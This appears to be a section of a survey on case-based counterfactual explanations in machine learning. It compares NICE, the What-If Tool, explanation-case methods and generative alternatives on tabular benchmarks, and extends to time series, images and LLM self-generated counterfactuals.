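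Warren and colleagues adapted the method because earlier experiments suggested that people learn more from changes in categories than from changes in numbers. They used a simplified version of the extension, with 20 explanation cases and no values from neighbours. They then converted numerical differences into categories in two ways.

The global method splits each numerical feature at its median. In Warren and colleagues' blood-alcohol data, the median weight is 94 kg, so a change from 90 to 100 kg becomes a change from "low" to "high". A change from 100 to 115 kg is lost, because both weights are "high". Average coverage over seven datasets was only about 39% when they rejected every counterfactual that lost a difference this way, and about 80% when they required just one difference to remain.

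The local method avoids the problem by describing the counterfactual's value as "higher" or "lower" than the query's. Its average relative distance was about 0.99, only slightly above the 0.93 for a version that chose the closest counterfactual, and below the global method's 1.05. But the wording loses information, because a driver who learns that a "higher" drinking time would have put him under the limit does not know how long to wait.

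Temraz and Keane instead used explanation cases to create training data for a rare class. In a herd where few cows fall ill, a model has few examples of illness to learn from. Suppose a healthy cow and a sick one match in breed, age and milk yield but differ in health history. For another healthy cow with no such counterpart, the method keeps her breed, age and milk yield and copies the sick cow's health history. The result is a synthetic example of a sick cow, although the model still has to classify it as sick.

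Temraz and Keane tested this on 25 variants of ten datasets with four kinds of classifier. They found it competitive with established methods, many of which create new examples by interpolating between existing ones. This is some indirect evidence that the constructed records resemble real ones, since nonsensical examples would tend to make a classifier worse. But a record that helps a classifier find a boundary may still not be sensible to show a person.

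Bayrak and Bach, in *When to Explain?*, are more cautious about constructed records. They consider it debatable whether explanations based on synthetic data suit fields that might affect people, animals or nature. Their system also stores pairs of records with different classes, but it shows users the real pairs instead of building a new record from them.

It decides which pairs to store by distance, with no limit on the number of differences. For each record, it calculates the average distance to the k nearest neighbours and uses this as a radius. If the radius is larger than the average for the whole dataset, it uses the dataset's average instead, so that an isolated record does not get paired with a very distant one. Every record of the other class within the radius forms an explanation case with the original record. In a dataset of 243 records about forest fires in Algeria, 137 had at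 least one such counterpart, which gave 141 explanation cases.

For a new query, the system retrieves the four most similar explanation cases, provided they are similar enough. It then reports in a short text how many of the similar records have the same class as the model's prediction for the query, and which changes went with a different class in those pairs. A bar chart shows the size and direction of the differences. If no stored pair is similar enough, the system gives no explanation. Bayrak and Bach designed it this way because they think people mainly need explanations for uncertain cases near the decision boundary. But a loan applicant refused by a wide margin may want an explanation just as much.

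The stored pairs are real, but advice drawn from them is less certain than a counterfactual the model has checked. In one of Bayrak and Bach's examples, the user reads that decisions change in similar cases when one feature rises by 0.14 and another falls by 0.05. They describe no step in which the model classifies the query with those changes, so the changes might not alter the model's prediction for the query. The 60 kg driver would have read that similar women were under the limit after an extra hour, even though the app would still have put her over it. Their system handles only tabular data with two classes, and they did not test its explanations on users.

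## Comparisons with other methods on benchmark datasets

In 2022, Brughmans and colleagues tested their method, NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations), by comparing case-based methods directly with methods that search among invented inputs. They designed NICE for organisations that must explain every decision quickly, such as lenders, which US law requires to give reasons for refusing credit. It therefore had to find a counterfactual for every prediction, work with any classifier and run fast.

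### How NICE builds a counterfactual

NICE starts with a real record and copies its values into the query until the model's output changes:

1. Find the query's nearest unlike neighbour among the training records that the model classifies correctly.
2. List the features on which the query and the neighbour differ.
3. For each listed feature, make a candidate by replacing the query's value with the neighbour's. Ask the model to score each candidate.
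4. Keep the candidate with the highest reward, and take its feature off the list.
5. If the model puts this candidate in the other class, return it. Otherwise, repeat steps 3 to 5, starting from the candidate instead of the query.

Each round makes the candidate match the neighbour on one more feature. If no earlier candidate changes the class, the method reaches one identical to the neighbour, which the model already puts in the other class, so it is guaranteed to end with a valid counterfactual. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) point out in *counterfactuals*, a paper on the software package of that name, that this guarantee holds only if the data include a correctly classified record with the desired prediction. If the two records differ in d features, the method tests at most d + (d − 1) + … + 1 = d(d + 1)/2 candidates, which is 21 for six features and 5,050 for a hundred.

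The reward in step 4 depends on which property the user wants:

- Sparsity: R = g
- Proximity: R = g / Δd
- Plausibility: R = g × Δe

Here g is the gain, or how far the new value moves the model's score towards the other class. Δd is the distance the new value adds between the candidate and the query, and Δe is how much it lowers the error of an autoencoder trained on the stored records. The sparsity reward needs no divisor because every round changes exactly one feature.

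For example, suppose a lender's model scores applicants from −1 to 1 and approves those above 0. It gives one applicant −0.40. The nearest approved customer differs from her in three features:

| Value copied from the customer | Gain | Distance added | Gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, $32,000 to $40,000 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.1 |
| Debts, $20,000 to $5,000 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Years in job, 2 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |

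The sparsity version stops after copying the debts, which raises the score to 0.05. The proximity version copies the income first, but the score is still −0.15. If the other gains stay the same, it then copies the years in the job, reaches 0.05 and stops. It changes two features instead of one, but the total distance is 0.18 instead of 0.30.

The two versions often return the same counterfactual. Brughmans and colleagues give an example from census data, where a model predicts that a 52-year-old who works 60 hours a week in sales earns less than $50,000 a year. The nearest unlike neighbour is 54, works 50 hours and has a capital gain of $5,178. Both versions change only the capital gain, while the plausibility version also changes the age to 54, probably because people with larger capital gains tend to be older. Since the capital gain is enough to change the class, the plausibility version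 must have copied the age first. The result may look more like the data, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the extra two years are needed to change the prediction.

The plausibility reward also has a flaw. If a change moves the score the wrong way and raises the autoencoder's error, g and Δe are both negative, so their product is positive and the change earns a reward.

No version of NICE is certain to find the best counterfactual, because NICE never undoes a change. Suppose a model approves only people who have both the higher income and the longer time in the job, but lower debts raise the score most at first. The sparsity version will copy the neighbour's debts, then the other two values, although changing income and time in the job would have been enough. *Class-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Counterfactual Explanation Generation* (Saleem, Raza and Williams, 2026) makes the related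 criticism that relying on one neighbour may miss better counterfactuals elsewhere, but it does not test NICE. Dandl and colleagues suggest running NICE again from the second-nearest neighbour, the third and so on, which would also make the counterfactuals more diverse.

### The What-If Tool

Brughmans and colleagues also tested a version of NICE that returns the neighbour unchanged. This is almost the same as the retrieval in the What-If Tool, an interactive program for examining models. The tool returns the nearest record that the model assigns to another class, even if that prediction is wrong.

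The What-If Tool also measures distance differently from NICE. According to Dandl and colleagues, it divides numerical differences by the feature's standard deviation. When two records differ on a categorical feature, it adds the probability that any two records share a value on that feature. If 90% of customers own a phone and 10% do not, that probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For a feature with ten equally common values, it is 0.1. NICE adds 1 in both cases. The What-If Tool is therefore less likely to return someone who differs from the query on a feature where most people are alike.

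### The 2022 benchmark

Brughmans and colleagues used 40 public datasets, each with two classes and at least 500 records. For each dataset, they trained a neural network and a random forest, then used ten methods to explain the predictions for 200 queries. Some of the datasets appear to be duplicates under different names. For example, "chess" and "kr_vs_kp" both have 3,196 records, 36 features and the same class balance. The results therefore rest on fewer than 40 independent datasets.

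Besides the four versions of NICE and the What-If Tool's retrieval, they tested five methods:

- Keane and Smyth's explanation-case method.
- SEDC, which works like the sparsity version of NICE but copies each feature's average or most common value instead of a neighbour's.
- DiCE, which searches for a diverse set.
- CFproto, which steers a search towards typical examples of the other class.
- GeCo, which uses a genetic algorithm, repeatedly altering and recombining the best candidates.

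For each query, they ranked the methods from 1 (best) to 10 on each property. A method that found no counterfactual got the worst rank, and tied methods shared the better rank. The tables and text of the paper disagree on a few figures. GeCo's coverage for the neural network, for example, is 49.4% in the table and 32.4% in the text. These are the tables' results for the neural network:

| Method | Coverage | Sparsity rank | Proximity rank | Plausibility rank | Valid under the other model |
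|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICE, unchanged neighbour | 100% | 5.17 | 5.10 | 3.10 | 94.3% |
| What-If Tool | 100% | 5.33 | 5.34 | 3.11 | 85.6% |
| NICE, plausibility | 100% | 3.33 | 3.48 | 3.27 | 81.3% |
| NICE, sparsity | 100% | 1.42 | 1.86 | 4.07 | 68.3% |
| NICE, proximity | 100% | 1.67 | 1.72 | 4.15 | 68.7% |
| SEDC | 78.4% | 3.16 | 4.10 | 5.31 | 45.6% |
| CFproto | 76.7% | 5.35 | 4.08 | 5.86 | 43.5% |
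| DiCE | 70.1% | 3.67 | 4.85 | 6.61 | 54.9% |
| Explanation cases | 62.7% | 4.39 | 5.34 | 6.66 | 43.4% |
| GeCo | 49.4% | 7.43 | 7.95 | 6.09 | 47.6% |

Unchanged real neighbours had the best plausibility ranks. For the random forest, they shared first place with the plausibility version of NICE, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The ranks in the table are based on the autoencoder's error, which the plausibility version was built to reduce. Brughmans and colleagues therefore also tried other measures, and unchanged neighbours did significantly better than the plausibility version on all of them. One of these measures, the average distance to the five nearest training records, can favour unchanged neighbours.

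The same neighbours ranked poorly on proximity and sparsity, where the sparsity and proximity versions of NICE came first. Part of this result follows from the design, because a candidate that takes only some of its values from the neighbour cannot be further from the query, or differ from the query in more features, than the neighbour does. The lead over SEDC, DiCE and the other independent methods is more informative because the design does not guarantee it. Since the table reports ranks, it does not show how much closer one method's counterfactuals were than another's.

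NICE was fast too. For the neural network, finding the unchanged neighbour took about 4 milliseconds, and the slowest version of NICE took 81 milliseconds. DiCE took over two minutes on average, but it could have been faster with the model's gradients, which a search can use to decide which way to change each feature. Brughmans and colleagues ran DiCE without gradients to give every method the same access to the model.

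### Validity under a second model

To approximate what happens when a bank replaces its model, Brughmans and colleagues checked whether each counterfactual for the neural network was also valid for the random forest, and vice versa. The percentages they report appear to cover only the counterfactuals that a method found, because GeCo's figure for the random forest (42.2%) is higher than its coverage (39.4%).

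Of the unchanged neighbours that explained the neural network's predictions, 94.3% were also valid for the forest, compared with 68.3% of the sparsity version's counterfactuals. When counterfactuals for the forest's predictions were tested on the neural network, the figures were 80.9% and 64.4%. One likely reason is that the sparsity version often stops just past the decision boundary, while the unchanged neighbour is usually further inside the other class.

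The test also favours real records, because both models were trained on the same data. A random forest usually reproduces the recorded classes of most of its training records. The unchanged neighbour is one of those records, and its recorded class is the one the counterfactual needs. This may explain why the figure was higher when the forest was used for checking. The What-If Tool, whose figure was 85.6%, can return records that the neural network misclassified, and the forest is likely to assign many of these to their recorded class instead.

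If a bank retrains its model on new customers, the retrieved customer may no longer be in the training data. The 94.3% therefore probably overestimates how often advice would still hold after such an update, although the gap between real neighbours and sparse counterfactuals may well remain.

### Why the explanation-case method did so much worse

Keane and Smyth's method covered almost 94% of queries in their own test, but in this comparison it covered only 62.7% for the neural network and 48.3% for the random forest. It also had the worst plausibility rank of all ten methods for both models.

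The method had no public code, so Brughmans and colleagues wrote their own version. Small implementation choices can affect the results, such as the tolerance for matching values or the number of neighbours to try when the first candidate fails.

The later benchmark also used harder data than Keane and Smyth's five datasets. Of its 40 datasets, 21 have at least 20 features. One has 1,212 records with 100 numerical features, so an explanation case would need two records of different classes that match on at least 98 features. Such datasets may contain few or no templates. Smyth and Keane's 2021 results also suggest that a single template often fails, since using more templates almost doubled coverage on average. Brughmans and colleagues tested the original method, not this extension.

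Both coverage figures can therefore be correct for the programs and datasets that produced them. A lender whose data has a dozen features might get a result closer to the first figure, and one with a hundred is likely to do worse than either average.

The ranking rule explains some of the poor ranks. For the neural network, the method failed on 37.3% of queries, which would add 3.73 to each of its average ranks if every failure was ranked 10. The counterfactuals it did find would then have an average sparsity rank of (4.39 − 3.73) / 0.627, or about 1.05, which is almost perfect. The same calculation for plausibility gives about 4.7, still worse than the 4.07 of the sparsity version of NICE.

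The method's successes must have ranked somewhat worse than these estimates, because when several methods failed on the same query, they shared a rank better than 10. The successes may also have come from easier queries, which makes the comparison with NICE inexact. Still, failures alone do not seem to explain the low plausibility. Only 43.4% of the counterfactuals the method found for the neural network were valid for the forest, which also suggests that many were in unusual places.

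### Real values in unreal combinations

Values taken from real records can still form an unrealistic combination, such as a one-bedroom house with six bathrooms. *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties* (2021) gives this example for a model that predicts whether a house would sell for more than $300,000.

NICE could produce such a house if the nearest unlike neighbour were much larger than the query:

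| Feature | Query | Nearest unlike neighbour | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Bathrooms | 1 | 6 | **6** |
| Floor area | 50 m² | 400 m² | 50 m² |
| Predicted price | Under $300,000 | Over $300,000 | Over $300,000 |

In real houses, the number of bathrooms rises with the number of bedrooms and the floor area. A model can therefore predict prices well while relying mostly on bathrooms, because few houses have a bathroom count that doesn't match their size. Copying the six bathrooms then gives the largest gain and changes the class at once, so the sparsity version stops. The counterfactual is valid, changes one feature and contains only values from real houses. But nobody would build six bathrooms in 50 square metres, and the training data contains no similar house to support the prediction.

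The risk grows with the distance between the query and the record that supplies the values. NICE takes values from the query's nearest unlike neighbour, which keeps that distance as small as the data allow. The explanation-case method first needs a pair of records that differ in at most two features, and the nearest such pair may be much further from the query. For example, two seven-bedroom houses that differ only in their bathrooms would be a sensible explanation case, but a poor source of values for a one-bedroom house. This could be one reason the explanation-case method ranks low on plausibility.

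The plausibility reward reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because NICE stops as soon as the predicted class changes. If it also copied the floor area and bedrooms, the result would be a real house. Dandl and colleagues therefore added an option that keeps copying features until the candidate is identical to the neighbour, and returns every valid candidate found along the way. A user can then choose one that changes more features but makes more sense.

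Another approach is to write rules for which combinations are possible. *PACE* (2026) describes a method that searches only among changes these rules allow. On 1,000 test cases, all its suggestions obeyed the rules, while two of the methods it was compared with scored 0.027 and 0.042 out of 1 on this measure. But only about 24% of its suggestions changed the model's output (its validity multiplied by its plausibility was 0.240). The comparison also favoured this method because it was scored on the same rules it followed.

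An expert has to write rules, whereas closeness to stored records can be calculated automatically. However, *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) warns that measures of closeness can lead to worse explanations for ethnic minorities if the model uses ethnicity, because the data are denser around the majority. A combination of feature values that is common within a small group may look implausible only because the dataset contains few people from that group.

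### Later comparisons

Researchers have since compared retrieval with other kinds of search and with generative methods, which learn patterns in the data and produce new records that fit them. In each comparison below, some of the researchers designed one of the methods being compared, and that method does well.

Dandl and colleagues compared the What-If Tool's retrieval and NICE with MOC, a genetic algorithm that looks for counterfactuals that no other candidate beats on every criterion. They used six datasets, five kinds of model and ten queries per dataset. The records retrieved by the What-If Tool were the furthest from the query and changed the most features, but were close to the training data, much as in the 2022 benchmark. MOC's counterfactuals were sparser than NICE's and often closer to the query, but less plausible.

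This comparison, however, used a modified version of NICE, which ran with all three rewards and continued until it had rebuilt the neighbour. As a result, many of its counterfactuals changed more features than necessary. The changes also made it slow, and with many features it took 17 times as long as MOC.

Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, found a different pattern. Their generative method, LAPACE, compresses each record into a few numbers and learns five typical points for each class. To explain a prediction, it moves in a straight line from the compressed query to each typical point of the wanted class and turns the points along each line back into full records. The first record that changes the model's output is usually close to the query, and the last is the typical point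 itself.

The LAPACE evaluation used four datasets and two kinds of model. Nearest-neighbour retrieval consistently produced some of the counterfactuals closest to the input, while LAPACE produced the most plausible ones on every dataset and model, as measured by the local outlier factor. In the 2022 benchmark, by contrast, real neighbours were relatively far from the input but the most plausible.

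The results on proximity are reversed largely because the two studies compared neighbours with different methods. Brughmans and colleagues included versions of NICE that move only part of the way towards each neighbour, and Jiang and colleagues included no such method. On plausibility, the local outlier factor gives better scores to typical records than to real but unusual ones, and many of LAPACE's typical points were in denser regions than their neighbours.

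Jiang and colleagues also retrained each model 20 times on different selections of the data, which resembles a bank's updates more closely than switching to another model trained on the same records. LAPACE's typical points stayed valid every time. But the method offers everyone the same five typical points for a class, so an applicant who is nearly eligible and one who is far from it would get the same final targets, although the earlier points on their paths would differ.

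A February 2026 comparison favours neighbour-based search on plausibility. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to change one feature at a time and to produce counterfactuals more often the better they score on a chosen mix of criteria. It compares this network with two other generative methods and with a version of DiCE that uses a KD-tree, an index for finding nearby points quickly. This version of DiCE is the closest to retrieval of the methods compared, although the paper does not specify whether it returns real records unchanged.

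The table shows their results for DiCE and CounterFlowNet on five datasets. The outlier scores are logarithms of the local outlier factor, so a lower score means a more typical record:

| Dataset | Outlier score, DiCE | Outlier score, CounterFlowNet | Numerical distance, DiCE | Numerical distance, CounterFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Bank marketing | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
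| Credit default | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Lending Club | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

DiCE had the best outlier score of all four methods on every dataset, and CounterFlowNet's counterfactuals were the closest to the query on numerical features. But CounterFlowNet changed more categories. On the income data, it changed 27% of the eight categorical features, or about two per counterfactual, while DiCE changed 5%, or fewer than one for every two counterfactuals. A distance that counts each changed category as 1, as NICE's does, could therefore put DiCE closer. When Furman, Marszałek and colleagues gave plausibility more weight in CounterFlowNet's training, its outlier score improved but its counterfactuals moved further from the query, so the trade-off between plausibility and closeness also appears within a single method.

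CEL, the July 2026 library of 14 methods and 18 datasets, does not test this NICE, though it includes an unrelated density model with the same name. Its case-based method is SACE, which Furman and colleagues credit to Keane and Smyth. Furman and colleagues report that SACE's counterfactuals were much further from the query than those of other methods that explain single predictions, and conclude that SACE's counterfactuals fitted the data best. Brughmans and colleagues had ranked the explanation-case method last on plausibility.

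The two programs may not do the same thing. Keane and Smyth's method changes at most two features, so it should be among the sparsest on datasets such as HELOC (23 features) or Digits (64), but Furman and colleagues name DiCE, CEGP and CADEX as the sparsest methods. CEL's result is therefore weak evidence about explanation cases in particular, though it is another example of more plausible counterfactuals being farther from the original instance.

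Two generative methods, C-CHVAE and PPCEF, also combined near-perfect validity with high plausibility in CEL. PPCEF, which shares two authors with CEL, uses a normalizing flow to steer its search towards dense regions. CEL also uses a normalizing flow to score plausibility, which favours PPCEF.

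## Tests on time series, images and text

The benchmarks so far used tables, where each feature means something by itself. A time series, such as a recording of a heartbeat, is a sequence of measurements, and a single measurement usually means little, as does a single pixel in a photograph. A patient learns nothing about the heart from reading that the model would have called the heartbeat normal if the 43rd reading had been 0.2 higher.

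Counting changed features is therefore no longer useful. Two recordings of heartbeats differ at almost every reading, if only slightly, so hardly any pair would meet Keane and Smyth's limit of two differences. A constructed counterfactual could meet the limit by changing two readings, but the result might contain a sudden jump that no heart produces. Schlegel and Seidl (2026) point out in *What-If Explanations Over Time* that a change at one moment may require matching changes at others to keep the pattern realistic.

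Distance can mislead too. Here are three short series:

| Series | Readings | Sum of differences from the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query, with one pulse | 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0 |
| The same pulse, one step later | 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 | 10 |
| No pulse | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

A reading-by-reading comparison puts the series without a pulse closer to the query than the series with the same pulse slightly later. Dynamic time warping corrects this by stretching and compressing the time axis to line up similar parts before comparing them. The series with the late pulse is then at distance 0 from the query, and the flat series is still at distance 5.

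Researchers have responded by changing larger units, such as a continuous segment of a series, a region of an image or a phrase in a text.

### Native Guide

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, start from the query's nearest unlike neighbour and use it as a guide for building something closer. The first version of their method, Native Guide, blends the two series:

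C* = βQ + (1 − β)C

Q is the query, C is the neighbour, and β is the weight on the query. The method raises β until just before the model's prediction would switch back to the query's class.

In one example, the model uses two years of weekly high temperatures to classify cities' climates as oceanic or Mediterranean. It classifies Rome as Mediterranean. Rome's nearest unlike neighbour is Milan, at a distance of 33.1, and the blended counterfactual is 5.3 from Rome. With Euclidean distance, the blend is therefore about 84% Rome and 16% Milan. Amsterdam needed a larger change, to a blend of about 37% Amsterdam and 63% Salamanca.

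A blend changes every reading a little and contains values that no city recorded, which makes it an exogenous counterfactual. It also doesn't show which weeks mattered. The later version of Native Guide copies real values from one segment instead:

1. Retrieve the nearest series in another class.
2. Find its most influential segment. For some neural networks, a class activation map can score how much each moment contributed to the prediction. The method looks for the continuous segment with the highest scores.
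3. Copy that segment into the query at the same position and run the model.
4. If the class has not changed, copy a longer segment and try again.

This is the same idea that NICE uses on tables, but with segments instead of single features. In one test, a model classified coffee beans as Arabica or Robusta from their spectra, and the method changed one continuous stretch of the spectrum that carries information about caffeine. Arabica contains less caffeine than Robusta, so the explanation pointed to a real difference between the beans.

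### The close counterfactual with a spike

Keane and colleagues use one signal to show what can go wrong without such a guide. The nearest real counterfactual was at an L1 distance of 38.29. Wachter and colleagues' method, which minimises a loss, generated one that was about a tenth as far away, at 3.88, and changed fewer readings. But it had an unnatural spike, and an out-of-distribution test flagged it as unlike the data. Keane and colleagues doubted that users would find either counterfactual plausible. They call the signal an EEG, a recording of brain activity, but it may be an ECG, a recording of a heartbeat, because they credit it to Delaney and colleagues, whose matching example is an ECG.

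L1 distance can favour spikes because it only adds up the differences. Raising one reading by 3 gives an L1 distance of 3, while raising a hundred readings by 0.1 each gives 10, although the second change may be invisible on a chart. Measuring the largest single difference reverses the ranking, with 3 for the first change and 0.1 for the second. On five public datasets, Delaney and colleagues found that the optimised counterfactuals were closer than the real neighbours by L1 distance but consistently further away by the largest single difference.

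They also used several detectors to check how many counterfactuals were out of distribution. The table shows two of these, the local outlier factor and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around the training data and flags anything outside it:

| Dataset | Outlier factor: optimised | Outlier factor: Native Guide | SVM: optimised | SVM: Native Guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
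| CBF | 9% | 0% | 69% | 50% |
| Chinatown | 11% | 0% | 44% | 7% |
| Coffee | 4% | 4% | 25% | 14% |
| ECG200 | 22% | 2% | 50% | 16% |
| Gunpoint | 19% | 23% | 18% | 11% |

Across four detectors and five datasets, Native Guide had the lower rate in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The ranking is more reliable than the rates, which vary by detector. For CBF, one detector flagged none of Native Guide's counterfactuals and another flagged half.

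Copying a segment does not guarantee a natural series either. If the neighbour's readings are higher than the original's throughout, the new series will have an unnatural step at each end of the copied segment.

### CONFETTI

Many recordings have several channels. A motion sensor, for example, may record movement in three directions at once. Paredes Cetina, Benguessoum and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Explainable AI (XAI) Method for Deep Learning-Based Multivariate Time Series Classification*, extend the approach to such data with a method called CONFETTI:

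1. **Retrieve.** Find the nearest series that the model puts in another class with a confidence of at least θ. If there is none, stop without an explanation.
2. **Copy a segment.** Take the neighbour's most influential segment, starting with a length of two time steps, and copy it into the query across all channels. Lengthen it until the model assigns the neighbour's class with confidence θ.
3. **Search inside the segment.** Use a genetic algorithm to choose which individual values to copy and which to leave alone. It looks for high confidence, few changed values and a short distance, and tries shorter segments as long as it keeps finding solutions.
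4. **Choose.** Return all the counterfactuals found, and recommend one according to a weight α that sets the importance of confidence against that of few changes.

Every value still comes from either the query or the neighbour, so the counterfactual is endogenous. If the network does not supply importance scores, CONFETTI skips the second step and searches directly.

Paredes Cetina and colleagues tested it on seven public datasets, with 30 to 207 time steps and 2 to 24 channels, and two kinds of neural network. They compared it with CoMTE, which replaces whole channels with the neighbour's, SETS, which swaps short patterns typical of each class, and TSEvo, an evolutionary search. These are the averages for one of the networks:

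| Method | Valid | Values left unchanged | L1 distance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONFETTI, set for few changes | 100% | 88% | 100 | 0.59 |
| CONFETTI, set for high confidence | 100% | 81% | 146 | 0.97 |
| CoMTE | 93% | 54% | 284 | 0.86 |
| TSEvo | 80% | 1% | 955 | 0.80 |
| SETS | 77% | 2% | 924 | 0.76 |

Confidence here is 1 minus the probability the model still gives to the original class. CONFETTI found a counterfactual for every query, and the second network gave similar results. The two CONFETTI rows show the usual trade-off, with a more confident prediction requiring more changes and a greater distance.

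The importance scores mainly reduced distance. Without them, retrieval and search still found counterfactuals with 100% validity, but the average L1 distance rose from 107 to 145 on one network and from 111 to 168 on the other.

The lead in unchanged values should be interpreted cautiously, because this measure again counts individual time points. CoMTE replaces whole channels, so it changes more values, but each channel keeps the shape of a real recording. CONFETTI can copy scattered values within a segment, which could bring back the jumps that Native Guide's continuous segments were meant to avoid. All the methods scored 0.99 for plausibility, so that measure doesn't show whether this happens. It checks whether the series nearest to a counterfactual belong to its predicted class, and a series with a small spike could easily pass. The comparison did not include Native Guide or any human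 participants.

### Swapping regions between photographs

For images, Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019 to take regions from a real photograph of the other class, which they call a distractor image. *Making Heads or Tails* (Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and tests it again. The method works on a neural network's internal description of a photograph, which in these tests is a 7 × 7 grid of cells, each holding a list of numbers that describes part of the picture.

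Suppose a network identifies a bird as one species of kingfisher, and someone asks why it did not choose another. The method takes a photograph of the other species, called the distractor, and tries replacing each of the query's 49 cells with each of the distractor's 49 cells. Of these 2,401 swaps, it keeps the one that most increases the probability of the other species. It repeats this until the prediction changes, then marks the swapped regions on both photographs.

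The method lets cells move to a different position because two birds rarely appear in the same place or pose. But it can then replace a wing with a head, which can change the prediction without showing how the two species differ.

Vandenhende and colleagues made two main changes. They used a second network to judge whether two cells show the same body part, and they let the method draw on several photographs of the other species. To measure the effect, they used bird photographs on which people had marked the position of each body part:

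| Version | Swaps between matching parts | Swaps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues' method | 8.3% | 5.5 | 0.8 s |
| With part matching | 22.0% | 6.8 | 1.0 s |
| With several photographs | 13.8% | 3.5 | 10.0 s |
| With both | 36.0% | 3.8 | 10.8 s |
| With both, testing only the most similar cells | 35.3% | 3.9 | 1.2 s |

Part matching alone made the swaps more sensible but required more of them. With more photographs to choose from, the method needed fewer swaps and matched parts more often, much as extra explanation cases improved Smyth and Keane's results on tabular data. Even in the best versions, only about a third of the swaps were between matching parts. Some of the others involved cells with no marked part, so they may still have made sense.

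Goyal and colleagues had found that people learning to tell bird species apart did better with these explanations and training examples than with examples alone. Vandenhende and colleagues compared their new method's explanations with Goyal and colleagues', using 25 online workers and 155 pairs of species with the names hidden. For each pair, the workers saw ten unlabelled photographs, studied ten explanations that blurred everything outside the marked regions, and then classified the same ten photographs. They got 80.5% right with the new method and 76.7% with Goyal and colleagues'. On photographs chosen because the new method matched parts better there, the scores were 82.1% and 64.3%. The larger gap suggests that mismatched parts hinder learning, but the choice of photographs exaggerates the new method's usual advantage.

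*Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), which continues this line of work, gives two reasons for using distractor images. Existing datasets supply them, and swapping small areas suits classes that differ only in details. The drawback is that the altered grid of numbers is not a picture, so the reader sees two real photographs with marked regions and has to imagine the counterfactual bird.

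Generative methods can show it, and some now work with regions too. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej, 2024) lets a model repaint only a chosen region, which the user can mark by hand. This shows which part of the picture changed, but the new content is invented.

### Counterfactuals for text

Retrieval for text needs a way to compare passages that use different words. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) suggests using embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning. A system could then return the passage from another class with the most similar embedding. For a negative film review, this might be a positive review of a similar film. But the two reviews could differ in nearly every sentence, and the reader would not know which difference mattered.

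Much recent work instead asks a language model to classify a text and then explain its prediction by rewriting the text so that it should get a different answer. To test validity, researchers give the new version to the same model in a fresh conversation. These counterfactuals are not case-based, but the same criteria apply to them.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven models on six datasets. Validity varied widely between tasks and was lowest on school mathematics, where it was below 10% for most models. In one example, a model correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to change the problem so that the answer would be 25, it raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model's answer was 26. Validity on the mathematics problems rose considerably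 when the earlier conversation remained visible to the model, although this should make no difference to the calculation. Leaving the conversation visible during a test can therefore make the explanations look better than they are.

Testing whether a rewritten text changes as little as possible is harder, because nobody can check every possible text. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by turning small tables into sentences. One table listed all 1,600 permitted combinations of a house's floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They asked each of seven models to classify every combination, so they could look up the smallest valid change for any house, which was its nearest unlike neighbour.

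When asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models usually gave a valid one but changed the input much more than necessary. For example, when asked to raise a predicted house price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 returned the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On a table of income data, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tables, only about 15% of answers to this second request were valid and made the smallest possible change.

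DeepSeek-R1 70B may have proposed invalid changes because it didn't predict its own answers. In the 30 samples of its written reasoning that were examined, it never tried to do so and often referred to the decision boundary of some other model. But telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21% to 23%. A program could at least catch the invalid changes by running each one through the model before showing it to anyone, as the case-based methods do.

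Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found better results for large models on ordinary text. They tested ten open models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. For film reviews, the share of rewrites that changed the prediction rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest. Each doubling in size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. The edits generally stayed close to the original wording, but they could not determine whether smaller edits would have worked.

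The tasks may explain much of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" is an obvious way to make a review positive, but a description of a house doesn't show where a model's price threshold lies. All the models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to list the words behind a prediction before changing them. With this step, the edits tended to stay closer to the original text and to fall more often on words people had marked as important, but they did not change the prediction more reliably. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to readers without being a better guide to the model.

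### What carries over from tables

The procedure of retrieving, copying and checking also works on data other than tables, but it gets harder as the two inputs become more difficult to line up. In a table, one person's income replaces another's. In a time series, values can be matched by time if the recordings are synchronized. In photographs, a program has to work out which regions show the same thing. Two reviews have no matching positions, which may be one reason why work on text relies more on rewriting than on copying.

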